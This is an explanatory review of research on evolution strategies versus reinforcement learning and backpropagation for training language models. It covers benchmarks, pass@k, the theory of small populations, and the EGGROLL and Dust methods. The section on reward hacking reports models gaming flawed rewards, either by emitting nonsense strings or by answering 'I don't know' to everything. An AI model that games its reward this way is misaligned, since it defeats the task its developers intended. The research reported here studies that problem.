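The evolution strategy still came first on all seven models, but its average lead over the best reinforcement-learning run fell from about 14 points to 7. The change matters most for the smallest model, whose 14.4 per cent Qiu and colleagues had cited in the first version as evidence that evolution could draw reasoning out of a model too weak for reinforcement learning to improve. The revised figures suggest that reinforcement learning had failed largely because of the particular implementation. Qiu and colleagues had also used the weaker runs to find that the evolution strategy usually matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many scored answers.

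The revised version, which Qiu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, also covers mathematics benchmarks and two kinds of puzzle. The claims for mathematics are much milder than the claim of nearly doubling the best score. Cognizant, an information technology company, says on its website that the method is "competitive with state-of-the-art RL methods" in mathematics.

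Cognizant promotes the method. Six of the nine authors work at its AI laboratory, and the other three did the work as interns there. This makes tests by other groups more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

In January 2026, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used Qiu and colleagues' code to compare the evolution strategy with GRPO on two small models and four tasks (*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*). GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by 3 or 4 points. Its largest win was on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, where it solved 37.6 per cent and the evolution strategy solved 15.2 per cent.

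For that model, the two groups got similar results from the evolution strategy (16.8 and 15.2 per cent) but very different ones from reinforcement learning (at most 14.9 per cent versus 37.6 per cent), so they disagree mainly about how well reinforcement learning can do. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation methods could explain this. Both groups found that 30 offspring are enough to improve a model with a billion or more weights, which few people had expected.

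### Finding a solution in many attempts

A model's accuracy on a single attempt can be a poor guide to its usefulness when a program can check its answers, because the user can ask many times and keep any answer that passes. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If a model gives $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ are right, the estimate for that problem is

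$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose model A has a 90 per cent chance per attempt of solving any problem in one half of a test and never solves the others, while model B has a 30 per cent chance on every problem. With one attempt at each problem, A solves 45 per cent and B solves 30. With two attempts, B leads by 51 per cent to 49.5, and with ten it solves 97 per cent while A solves 50.

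Reinforcement learning tends to make successful answers more likely at the expense of rarer ones. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an evolution strategy on models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On school mathematics problems, the two methods typically did equally well when models had two attempts at each problem, and the evolution strategy did better with more attempts. Given enough attempts, some models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning did worse than they had before fine-tuning. This never happened with the evolution strategy in tests of up to 128 attempts.

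The researchers also counted the problems that a 7-billion-weight mathematics model gained and lost through fine-tuning. Across three benchmarks, the version fine-tuned by the evolution strategy solved 84 problems that the original had got wrong, and lost 24 that the original had got right. A version that another group had fine-tuned by reinforcement learning gained 52 and lost 106. This version was also more often confidently wrong. In over a quarter of its losses, it gave the same wrong answer nearly every time it attempted the problem.

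Pass@k checks only final answers, so a model gets credit for reaching the right number by bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. The model card *Qwen2.5 Math 7B ES* (2026), which accompanies one of the evolved models, notes that training also rewarded such answers. Luck probably doesn't fully explain the evolution strategy's lead over reinforcement learning at high numbers of attempts, because it also overtook reinforcement learning as attempts increased when Hayes and colleagues took each model's most common answer as its final one.

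Hayes and all his co-authors work at Cognizant's laboratory. But in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), none of whom co-wrote the Cognizant papers, also found broader coverage with evolution strategies than with GRPO. The advantage when a model gets many attempts therefore has better support than the large lead on Countdown.

### The reward-hacking claim

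Qiu and colleagues also claimed that their method is less prone to reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers didn't want. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B to give short answers, using the score

$$R = -\left|\text{length of answer} - \text{length of shortest correct answer}\right|$$

For the prompt "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer was "Red", so any three characters would earn a perfect score. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols. A larger penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour stopped this. Models trained with the evolution strategy scored about as well without such a penalty and produced no nonsense in the reported runs.

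They attribute this to the way an evolution strategy maximises the average score of many copies of the model with random noise added to their weights. If a trick works only at one exact setting of the weights, most of the copies will fail at it. This is plausible for strings of symbols that need precise weights, but some tricks work very well despite the noise.

The evidence is also limited. The main comparison covers one model and one badly designed score, with four runs at each of two settings of the evolution strategy. If the method hacked this score in 31 per cent of runs, all eight runs would still be clean about one time in twenty.

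Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), at the same laboratory, have since reported a counterexample in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked a model trivia questions and, separately, whether it knew the answers. They first trained it with an evolution strategy, rewarding it only when its claim to know or not know matched its performance. The model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question, which let it truthfully deny knowing any answer but reduced its accuracy almost to zero.

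This trick survives noise because a slightly altered model can still say "I don't know". A lower learning rate prevented the complete collapse, but accuracy still fell from about 43 to 36 per cent. Park and colleagues got better results by also rewarding correct answers, which kept accuracy at about 42 per cent and made the model much better at judging what it knew. So the evolution strategy avoided one loophole that GRPO exploited, but it exploits others, as evolutionary algorithms have done since Karl Sims's falling towers.

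### A parent that improves while every offspring does worse

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies to fine-tune Qwen-2.5-7B on Countdown and on 4-by-4 Sudoku for 500 generations each, and scored the parent and its 30 offspring in every generation. Early in a run, many offspring beat the parent. Partway through, the share that did so fell to almost zero and stayed there, yet the parent kept improving, even though evolutionary algorithms are supposed to work by finding better candidates.

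The same pattern appeared in another 7-billion-weight model and in a 60,000-weight network trained from random weights to read handwritten digits. The pattern was clearest when the program scored every model on all 800 training problems. With fewer problems the scores are less reliable, so some offspring beat the parent by luck.

A made-up example shows how this is possible. Suppose the parent is partway up a ridge in a space with billions of dimensions. Any random step of the usual size goes so far off the ridge that it lowers the score by 10 points. The slope along the ridge then adds or subtracts about 1 point, depending on the direction of the step, so the offspring score between about 8 and 12 points less than the parent. Standardising the scores removes the 10-point loss they share, and the program can use the remaining differences to find which directions go up the ridge.

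The parent then takes a much shorter step than its offspring did, about an eleventh as long with Qiu and colleagues' settings. The loss from leaving a curved ridge grows with the square of the distance, so the parent loses only a 120th of 10 points, or 0.08. Its gain from the slope shrinks much less, to about half a point, because the useful parts of the 30 noise lists add up. Overall, the parent gains about 0.42 points, although no offspring came close to matching it.

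Dailey and colleagues tested each part of this explanation. To measure the effect of distance, they took models from several points in a run and made 300 noisy copies at each of several noise scales. Before fine-tuning, noise spread the scores out but hardly changed their average. By generation 100, larger noise consistently lowered the average, and by generation 500 the Sudoku scores at the usual noise scale were several standard deviations below the parent's.

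They then tested whether relative scores still contain information at that distance. They tried the same 300 directions at small and large noise scales, and the scores at the two scales were mostly positively correlated. A direction that scored well close to the parent also tended to score well far away, even when every distant model was worse than the parent. One reason is that random steps in so many dimensions are almost equally long. If the score surface curves about equally in all directions, this curvature lowers every offspring's score by nearly the same amount.

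Averaging is the third part of the explanation. Dailey and colleagues compared the usual update with one that followed only the best of the 30 offspring, scaled down to the length of a normal step. The parent still improved, but clearly less. We should expect this if scores rise steadily in one direction. The best of 30 random directions then points about 2.04 standard deviations that way on average, and a step along it gives about 37 per cent of the useful movement that an equally long step gives when all 30 are averaged.

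### Why smaller noise doesn't help

Dailey and colleagues tried smaller noise scales of 0.0001 and 0.00025. More offspring beat the parent, but the parent improved much less over the run.

This happens because accuracy changes jaggedly with the weights. A tiny change can alter one token and, with it, the whole answer. Over very short distances, these accidental changes hide the slope. Over very long distances, differences in curvature hide it. In the researchers' model, the expected movement in the useful direction is

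$$\frac{\alpha\,\lVert g\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^2) + \frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{\sigma^2}}}$$

Here $\lVert g\rVert$ is the steepness of the slope, $\sigma_\xi$ is the size of the accidental changes in score, and $\mathrm{tr}(Q^2)$ adds up the squared curvatures in all directions. Increasing $\sigma$ makes the accidental changes matter less and the curvature matter more. The best compromise is

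$$\sigma_* = \left(\frac{2\,\sigma_\xi^2}{\mathrm{tr}(Q^2)}\right)^{1/4}$$

At this noise scale, if the fitness landscape curves equally in 100 directions and the slope is weak, the average offspring should score nearly 5 standard deviations below the parent. Almost no offspring will beat the parent, even though the noise scale is the best available. Experiments on Sudoku also favoured an intermediate noise scale. The paradox can therefore be a by-product of good settings. Very large noise has the same result, however, so a run in which all offspring score below the parent isn't necessarily a good one.

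### Fifteen thousand steps sideways

The model also explains how 30 offspring can be enough for 7 billion weights. Each noise list splits into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it:

$$\varepsilon_i = u_i\,\hat{g} + \varepsilon_i^{\perp}$$

where $\hat{g}$ is the direction of steepest improvement and $u_i$ is how far the noise points that way. On a straight slope with exact scores, offspring $i$ has a standardised score of about $u_i$. Its contribution to the update is therefore $u_i^2$ in the useful direction and $u_i\,\varepsilon_i^{\perp}$ sideways. A square is never negative, so the useful contributions add up. An offspring that went the wrong way gets a negative score, and the program moves the parent away from it. The sideways contributions point in random directions and mostly cancel.

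With $d$ weights and $N$ offspring, the parts of the update have typical lengths of

$$\text{useful: } \alpha \qquad\qquad \text{sideways: } \alpha\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

With 7 billion weights and 30 offspring, the part of the update perpendicular to the gradient is about 15,000 times as long as the part along it. The update is therefore a very poor estimate of the gradient, with a correlation of less than 0.01 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for the evolution strategy that trained a network to recognise digits in 2017.

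But a step doesn't need a high correlation with the gradient to improve the model. Moving sideways costs nothing where the ground is flat, and in a large language model it is nearly flat in most directions. The expected change in score is roughly

$$\alpha\,\rho\,\lVert g\rVert - \frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}(Q)$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of the useful movement that survives the jaggedness and curvature, and $\mathrm{tr}(Q)$ is the total curvature. The number of offspring affects only the cost of moving sideways. Once that cost is small, more offspring hardly help. In the example of the ridge, the parent would gain nothing with 5 offspring, 0.42 points with 30, and 0.50 with 1,000. Dailey and colleagues found a similar levelling off at about 30 offspring on Sudoku, although the step itself kept getting shorter as they added more.

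Pretraining helps by giving the model enough ability for its noisy copies to score differently. A language model with random weights would write gibberish, so every noisy copy would score zero on Sudoku and the program would have nothing to compare. The digit-reading network could start from random weights because even random guesses are right about a tenth of the time. Pretraining also seems to leave the model with many useful variants whose weights are close to its own. Before fine-tuning, noise at the usual scale left the average score almost unchanged and made some copies better.

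Qiu and colleagues suggest that the success of fine-tuning with 30 offspring may be related to earlier evidence that fine-tuning needs only a few independent directions in the space of weights. If so, the search is easier than the number of weights implies, as Salimans and colleagues argued in 2017. Success at fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that 30 offspring could also have produced the pretrained model.

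### Sideways drift and lost skills

Sideways movement that is harmless for Sudoku might still damage other skills, because the program scores only the skill being trained. Abdi and colleagues checked for such damage while training a model of 1.5 billion weights on Countdown, by repeatedly testing it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a description. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy stopped improving much after about 200 generations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best value, whereas with GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

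After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had also moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95 per cent of the weights practically unchanged, moving them by less than one millionth, while the evolution strategy changed nearly all the weights. Abdi and colleagues think these larger and more widespread changes explain the forgetting.

Large movement is what the arithmetic predicts, whether or not the model forgets anything. According to Dailey and colleagues, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that the weights drift almost exactly as far as a random walk would take them. After $T$ steps, the squared distance is about

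$$\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

With Qiu and colleagues' settings, 500 steps move a typical weight by about 0.002. That is 2,000 times the threshold Abdi and colleagues used, but only twice the noise the program adds to make a single offspring.

Other studies found less forgetting. Ba, Zheng and colleagues report that most of the movement in the weights has little effect on what the model does and doesn't necessarily damage performance on tasks outside the training. Hayes and colleagues found fewer losses in performance than with reinforcement learning. They also cite work from their laboratory in which the evolution strategy kept a model's outputs closer to the original model's on the task it was learning.

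These findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. Hayes and colleagues counted losses in mathematics, the subject they had trained the model on, so their results don't show whether it got worse at continuing descriptions. Abdi and colleagues tested an unrelated skill, but only one, in one model, and much of the damage came after further training had stopped helping. Under the formula, stopping early and using more offspring would both limit the drift, and four times as many offspring would halve it.

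### Whether this is still evolution

In the older evolution strategy of Rechenberg and Schwefel, an offspring replaced its parent if it scored at least as well. At the noise scale where the paradox occurs, no offspring would qualify, so that procedure would stop. Their one-fifth rule would then reduce the noise until chance changes in accuracy hid the slope. The modern method can continue without any offspring that matches its parent, so it seems fair to ask whether it selects anything.

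The method can be called gradient estimation because its offspring act only as measurements. The program discards all 30, including the best, and calculates a new parent that matches none of them. Offspring with below-average scores count negatively, which has no parallel in nature because an animal cannot have fewer than zero descendants. On average, the update follows the gradient of the cloud's average score upward, and adding offspring only makes the update less noisy. Dailey and colleagues instead describe the method as a new paradigm, partly because accurate gradient estimation looks impossible with so few offspring. But an estimate can be very inaccurate at each step and still be right on average, which is also how evolution strategies trained a network to recognise digits in 2017.

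Supporters of the evolutionary description can point out that selection has never required offspring to be better than their parents. It depends on relative fitness. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors spread although each generation does worse than the last. The update also has the same form as the covariance term in Price's equation. If we treat the noise in each weight as a trait, the update is

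$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i = \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,\, \varepsilon_i)}{\text{standard deviation of } R_i}$$

A change to a weight becomes part of the next parent to the extent that offspring with that change scored better than the others. Sexual populations work in a similar way, since an animal passes on a mixture of its genes rather than its whole genome. The method doesn't depend on negative contributions, because adding the same constant to all the standardised scores would make every contribution positive without changing the average update. It would, however, make each update noisier.

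Park and colleagues add that the method varies whole models first and scores their behaviour afterwards, as natural selection does with organisms. They compare reinforcement learning to conditioning, in which a reward strengthens a particular action.

The method can be described both as evolution and as following a gradient. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande showed that, when traits vary in a bell curve and fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is, selection changes the traits' averages according to the gradient of the logarithm of mean fitness, adjusted for how the traits vary together. Selection on a population of variants is therefore a way of following a gradient, in animals as well as in language models. It is reasonable to call the method evolution because it still has variation, inheritance and unequal contributions to the next generation. However, a wild population keeps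 its variation from one generation to the next, while this program discards all 30 variants and starts again from a single parent.

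## Training language models from scratch without backpropagation, 2025–2026

Every model in those fine-tuning experiments had already gone through pretraining, the stage in which backpropagation turns random weights into a model that can predict text. Since 2025, several groups have tried to pretrain small language models without backpropagation, and one claims its method rivals backpropagation.

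### Why random weights are a harder start

An untrained model's noisy copies would all score zero on a task like Sudoku, but they can differ at predicting text, which is scored on a continuous scale. Researchers often use bits per byte, the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the byte that came next. A byte can take 256 values, so a model that gives them all equal probability scores 8 bits. A noisy copy that gives slightly more probability to the space character gets a slightly lower, better score, so the copies' scores already differ in the first generation.

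Training a language model from scratch without backpropagation is difficult because the model has so much to learn. Changing the weights along a few directions may be enough for fine-tuning, but a new model has to learn spelling, grammar and everything else. According to *Zeroth-order Kronecker optimization for pretraining language models* (2025), the useful information in a pretraining gradient lies along many directions. In *Zeroth Order Optimization for Pretraining Language Models*, Allaire, Ghazvini Nejad and colleagues name the number of dimensions as the main obstacle.

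Population size matters more in pretraining than in fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced MeZO, which compares just two noisy copies of the model per update and needs no more memory than running the model. It worked for fine-tuning large models, although theory had predicted that it would be catastrophically slow. It is much less suitable for pretraining. When Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a language model from random weights in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, a population of two did far worse than larger ones trained on the same text.

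Large populations use a graphics processor (GPU) inefficiently, because it can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from memory. When one model answers 1,024 users at once, the GPU fetches each weight once and uses it 1,024 times, whereas with 1,024 offspring it must fetch 1,024 versions of each weight and use each version once. A layer that connects 4,096 inputs to 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, or 34 megabytes at two bytes each, so 1,024 versions take up 34 gigabytes. Researchers who fine-tune with 30 offspring can keep the GPU busy by giving each one hundreds of problems, but this doesn't help with a million offspring.

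### Noise from two thin matrices

Sarkar and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, call their solution EGGROLL (Evolution Guided GeneRal Optimisation via Low-rank Learning). For a layer with $m$ outputs and $n$ inputs, each offspring's noise is

$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}\,AB^{\mathsf T}$$

where $A$ is an $m$ by $r$ table of random numbers, $B$ is an $n$ by $r$ table, and $r$, the rank, is small. With $r = 1$, $A$ and $B$ are just lists, and the noise in row $i$ and column $j$ is $a_i b_j$. The 4,096 by 4,096 layer then needs 8,192 random numbers per offspring in place of 16.8 million.

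The GPU never has to build $E$. If $M$ is the parent's table of weights and $u$ is the input, the offspring's output is

$$(M + \sigma E)\,u = Mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{r}}\,A\,(B^{\mathsf T}u)$$

All offspring share $M$, so the GPU can fetch it once and use it for all of them. With $r = 1$, $B^{\mathsf T}u$ is a single number that scales the list $A$, which adds about 8,000 multiplications to the 16.8 million already needed. Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL reaches up to 91 per cent of the speed of simply running the model on a large batch. For large populations and models with billions of weights, it was about a hundred times as fast as an ordinary evolution strategy.

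An obvious worry is that such simple noise can find only simple improvements. In a rank-one table, every row is a multiple of the same list. But the update adds up the noise from all the offspring, and a sum of simple tables need not be simple:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1\\ -2 & 0 & -1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1\\ -2 & 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

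Neither row of the sum is a multiple of the other. In general, $N$ offspring give an update whose rank is the smallest of $Nr$, $m$ and $n$, so 4,096 offspring with $r = 1$ are enough to give the large layer a full-rank update. *Zeroth-order Kronecker optimization for pretraining language models* warns that low-rank methods may throw away part of the gradient. The warning applies most to methods that keep searching the same few directions, whereas EGGROLL draws new ones for each offspring.

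Rank-one noise also has more extreme values than ordinary noise, because each value is the product of two random numbers. This seems to do little harm. Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with OpenAI's evolution strategy on 16 reinforcement-learning tasks, and EGGROLL did better on seven, worse on two and about equally well on the rest.

### A language model made of integers

To test EGGROLL on pretraining, Sarkar and colleagues designed a model that backpropagation can't easily train. All its weights are 8-bit integers, and it relies on 8-bit arithmetic cutting off results that are too large, instead of using a typical nonlinear function such as $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Integer arithmetic takes little compute, but its results change in jumps, so the ordinary gradient can't guide training. The model is recurrent, with six layers of 256 units, and it learned to predict text from a collection called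 MiniPile one character at a time.

The researchers varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576, always with 16 sequences of text per step. The largest population ran on a single GPU. Larger populations did better, and the best score was 3.40 bits per byte (lower is better). A transformer (the usual design for language models) with the same number of layers and units scored 3.58 after training by backpropagation on batches of the same size.

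The transformer is a weak baseline because it was trained with plain gradient descent, which uses the same learning rate for every weight. Transformers learn much faster with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight, so practitioners nearly always use it. The two models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Neither score is good in absolute terms. The compression program gzip reduces a standard sample of Wikipedia to about 2.9 bits per byte, though that is different text.

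The largest population also used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer. The gap in arithmetic operations was probably even larger, since a small transformer processing 16 sequences at a time leaves much of a modern GPU idle. Sarkar and colleagues describe the result as a way to get more from limited text by using more computation, and their experiment supports that. But the extra computation could also be used to train a larger transformer, or to train on the same text several times.

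EGGROLL did better against backpropagation in fine-tuning, though the result depended on the model. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, it raised a 1.5-billion-weight RWKV-7 model to 35 per cent accuracy, while GRPO reached 23 per cent on the same GPU in the same time. RWKV-7 is recurrent and needs little memory per answer, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. On Qwen transformers, the two methods performed about equally.

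### When the update approaches the gradient

Sarkar and colleagues also proved a result about what evolution strategies do as the number of weights, $d$, grows. On average, an evolution strategy follows the gradient of the cloud's average score, which may differ from the gradient at the parent. With one weight, we can write the score near the parent as

$$F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon) \approx F(\theta) + a\,\sigma\varepsilon + \frac{b}{2}\,\sigma^2\varepsilon^2 + \frac{c}{6}\,\sigma^3\varepsilon^3$$

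where $a$ is the slope, $b$ the curvature and $c$ the rate at which the curvature changes. Multiplying by $\varepsilon$, dividing by $\sigma$ and averaging, as the evolution strategy does, gives

$$a + \frac{c\,\sigma^2}{2}$$

The curvature cancels because it changes the scores of opposite steps equally. Each weight can add a small amount to the remaining error, and the total can be as large as a multiple of $\sigma^2 d$. With a noise scale of 0.001, $\sigma^2 d$ is 1 for a million weights and 100 for 100 million. Reducing the noise scale to 0.0001 brings the value for 100 million weights down to 1.

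If the noise scale shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$ as models grow, the average update approaches the gradient. If it shrinks exactly as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$, some error remains, and if it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit. The result holds even if the score jumps in places, as long as it is smooth near the parent. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, under stricter conditions on smoothness and noise, EGGROLL's update also approaches the gradient, even with $r = 1$.

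The theorem describes the average update over an infinite population. It doesn't give the number of offspring needed to get close to that average, and evaluating offspring is the main use of compute in pretraining. It also doesn't explain why the integer model learned, because it requires the noise to keep shrinking and an integer weight can't change by less than 1. Where the theorem applies, it weakens one argument for evolution, that it favours broad peaks over narrow ones. An update that matches the parent's gradient loses this advantage, and backpropagation can compute that gradient in one backward pass.

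### Dust: noise in the activations

In *Dust*, published by the research laboratory Q Labs in October 2026, Dahal, Mandal and colleagues add noise to the network's activations, the numbers that layers pass on while processing text, rather than to its weights. They add it separately at every token. They call Dust the first zeroth-order method competitive with backpropagation at pretraining transformers.

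Suppose a layer has weights $W$ and receives the inputs $x_t$ at token $t$. Dust changes its outputs from $Wx_t$ to

$$Wx_t + \sigma a_t$$

where $a_t$ is a list of random numbers. It then measures how much the noise improved the model's predictions. Noise at one token can affect predictions further on, so the reward $r_t$ also counts later improvements, at a discount $\gamma$:

$$r_t = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{\,s-t}\, c_s$$

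Here $c_s$ is the improvement at token $s$. If the noise improves the prediction at its own token by 0.02, worsens the next by 0.01 and improves the one after by 0.04, and $\gamma$ is 0.5, its reward is $0.02 - 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.025$. Averaging the noise over many draws, weighted by reward, gives an estimate $\hat{g}_t$ of how the layer's outputs should change. The program multiplies this by the inputs, which it already knows, to get the change in the weights:

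$$\Delta W \propto \sum_t \hat{g}_t\, x_t^{\mathsf T}$$

This leaves much less to estimate, because the 4,096 by 4,096 layer has 16.8 million weights but only 4,096 outputs. By the square-root rule for evolution strategies, 64 random draws should give an estimate for the outputs with a correlation of about 12.5 per cent. Matching that with noise in the weights would take about 262,000 offspring. The advantage is smaller to the extent that noise at different tokens interferes. A single forward pass also tests separate noise at thousands of tokens, which Q Labs calls a "virtual population". The term is fair, because adding $\sigma a_t$ to the outputs has the same effect as adding $\sigma a_t x_t^{\mathsf T}/\lVert x_t\rVert^2$ to the weights for that token alone.

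Disturbing activations is an old idea. The workshop paper *Zoop it! Efficient Zero-Order Optimization with Output Perturbation* had also proposed it for language models, to avoid the high variance of disturbing every weight. It is less general than disturbing weights, because the formula for $\Delta W$ holds only when the layer multiplies its inputs by weights. Backpropagation uses the same formula for its last step, and Dust replaces the part of backpropagation that carries the error back from one layer to the next.

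Dust disturbs different types of layer in separate passes to limit interference, as the Chinese technology site 机器之心 explains in *不用反向传播，也能预训练Transformer，Jeff Dean投的这家公司出成果了* (2026). An attention module determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. For the parts inside it, Dust rewards noise that moves the module's output in the direction already estimated to be useful, rather than using the prediction error directly.

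### How well Dust trains

Dahal and colleagues trained transformers with about 2 million to 243 million weights on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Dust came close to backpropagation at large populations, and beat it in several settings, when both methods used plain gradient descent and passed over the text once. With AdamW, a common version of Adam, Dust fell behind. According to 机器之心, some of the reported wins come from curves fitted to the results rather than completed training runs.

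Dust also needs far more computation than backpropagation. On Q Labs' standard test, which trains a model of 37.7 million weights on 10 million tokens, it took 1.76 hours. Backpropagation uses about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or $2.3 \times 10^{15}$ for this test. A modern data-centre GPU would take a few seconds to do that at good efficiency, or perhaps a minute at the lower efficiency of a model this small. 机器之心 reports that Dust's developers think it must use several orders of magnitude less computation before it can replace backpropagation.

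The claim that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as EGGROLL refers to a version of EGGROLL that Q Labs adapted to transformers. In the tests that 机器之心 describes, EGGROLL with 16,384 offspring did worse than Dust with 64 draws of noise, which is 256 times fewer. The larger figures are, in Q Labs' words, "based on our extrapolations". At those ratios, EGGROLL would need between 64,000 and 640,000 offspring to match Dust with 64 draws. Sarkar and colleagues ran over a million on a small model, so somebody could test at least part of the extrapolation directly. The ratio of population sizes also isn't the ratio of compute, because each draw in Dust contains noise for every token and takes several passes.

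The model with 243 million weights beat one about 120 times smaller at most population sizes, although researchers had expected zeroth-order methods to get worse as networks grow. This makes sense if the difficulty depends mainly on the number of outputs in a layer, which grows more slowly than the number of weights. But larger models usually predict text better under backpropagation too, so a better measure would be how far each model falls short of an identical one trained by backpropagation.

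Dahal and colleagues also found that the direction of Dust's updates stayed well aligned with backpropagation's in tests of up to a billion tokens. The longest actual pretraining run reported by 机器之心 used 20 million tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion, 15,000 times as many.

Q Labs developed Dust and published the report on its own website. The code is public, and 机器之心 reports a replication by SOTAAZ Lab. With plain gradient descent and a single pass over the text, the replication largely reproduced the results, but the difference between Dust and backpropagation was small, and Dust did not show the clear advantage that Q Labs had emphasised. With a better optimiser or several passes over the same text, backpropagation did clearly better and needed much less computation. Dust is good evidence that a zeroth-order method can pretrain a small transformer, but there is little reason yet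 to prefer it to backpropagation.

### A contest without backward passes

Q Labs also set up a public contest, described in its *Noise* (2026), that bans backpropagation. Entrants had to train the 37.7-million-weight model on the same 10 million tokens in at most one pass. Dust with AdamW set the starting record with a validation loss of 4.167, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 65 equally likely tokens. Within ten days the record fell to 3.676, or about 40 tokens. This beat backpropagation with Adam (3.769), but backpropagation still did better when it used the same optimiser as the record entry.

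The time to reach a loss of 4.2 fell from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds. Part of this speedup came from dividing the work among several GPUs, so the amount of computation fell by a smaller factor. Q Labs also notes that most of the records refine earlier ones and suit this test.

The improvement behind both records came from replacing random noise with a Hadamard cycle, a complete set of orthogonal patterns of +1 and −1. For two outputs with slopes $g_1$ and $g_2$, the patterns are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Small disturbances in these patterns change the score in proportion to $g_1 + g_2$ and $g_1 - g_2$, so adding the two changes isolates $g_1$ and subtracting them isolates $g_2$. Q Labs describes this as measuring the effect of every neuron "without a population". The method trains without backpropagation, but it uses neither random variation nor selection, so these records are weaker evidence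 for evolution than the contest's earlier results.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Most of these comparisons hold one resource equal and let another vary:

| Comparison | Text | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues: integer model against a transformer with plain gradient descent | Same batch size | About 180 times the GPU-hours for EGGROLL | EGGROLL ahead |
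| Sarkar and colleagues: fine-tuning RWKV-7 on Countdown | Different number of answers | Same GPU and time | EGGROLL ahead of GRPO |
| Dahal and colleagues: one pass with plain gradient descent | Equal | Much more for Dust | About level |
| Q Labs: one pass with AdamW | Equal | Much more for Dust | Backpropagation ahead |

If text is scarce and computation is plentiful, a comparison can reasonably hold only the text equal, but backpropagation must then be allowed to use the extra computation too. Q Labs has shown that this can help a great deal. In its earlier q0 project, several models learned from the same text and from one another, and 机器之心 reports that this made training about 12.9 times as data-efficient as it was for the reference model. If computation is the limit, both methods should get the same number of GPU-hours, including those used to find good settings. Each method should also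 use the optimiser that suits it best, because a developer who would never train a transformer with plain gradient descent learns little from a tie under it.

Backpropagation normally stores every layer's activations for the backward pass, which takes a lot of memory. Checkpointing stores only some of them and recomputes the rest, which takes roughly one extra forward pass. In *Memory Savings at What Cost*, Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues point out that advocates of alternatives usually compare them with backpropagation without checkpointing. Panchal and colleagues found that zeroth-order methods save memory but need more computation and take longer to train. In an earlier version of the study, *The Cost of Avoiding Backpropagation* (2025), backpropagation with checkpointing was consistently more accurate and learned faster with about the same memory.

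Checkpointing doesn't remove every memory problem. Sarkar and colleagues could not run GRPO on a model of 14 billion weights because the extra numbers that Adam stores took too much memory. EGGROLL could train the model, and raised its score on the 2024 version of AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13 to 30 per cent. Adapters, which train far fewer weights, would also have saved memory with backpropagation, so a fair test would include them.

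Backpropagation still outperforms evolution when a model is differentiable and each token supplies a graded score, as in nearly all pretraining today. No evolved population has matched it at equal computation in these experiments.

### Where evolution has a use

Evolution is more useful when a step between the weights and the score has no gradient, such as a call to another program. It can also train directly for a result that depends on many answers together. Sarkar and colleagues, for example, used EGGROLL to optimise pass@k, which GRPO is poor at improving.

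Compressed models are another promising case. Developers often quantise a finished model to save memory, rounding its weights to a coarse grid of integers. Cognizant AI Lab's *Quantized Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes why quantised models are hard to train. If the grid points are 1 apart and each update is 0.2, every update rounds to zero and the weight never moves. The lab's method adds the amount lost to rounding to the next update. After three updates the total is 0.6, which rounds to 1, so the weight moves one step and −0.4 carries over. The lab claims that any system that can run a quantised model can therefore also fine-tune it, and reports large gains in reasoning accuracy on quantised Qwen models.

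Sarkar and colleagues tried something similar with a 7-billion-weight RWKV-7 model. After they rounded its weights to 8-bit integers, it could not solve any of the school mathematics problems in their test. They then used EGGROLL to bring its predictions closer to the original model's, and it could again solve some of the problems.

Backpropagation can also train models with rounded weights. Many developers keep a precise copy of the weights during training, use the rounded weights to make predictions, and calculate the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. The precise copy takes up extra memory, so evolution's advantage is greatest on a device with just enough memory to run the rounded model.
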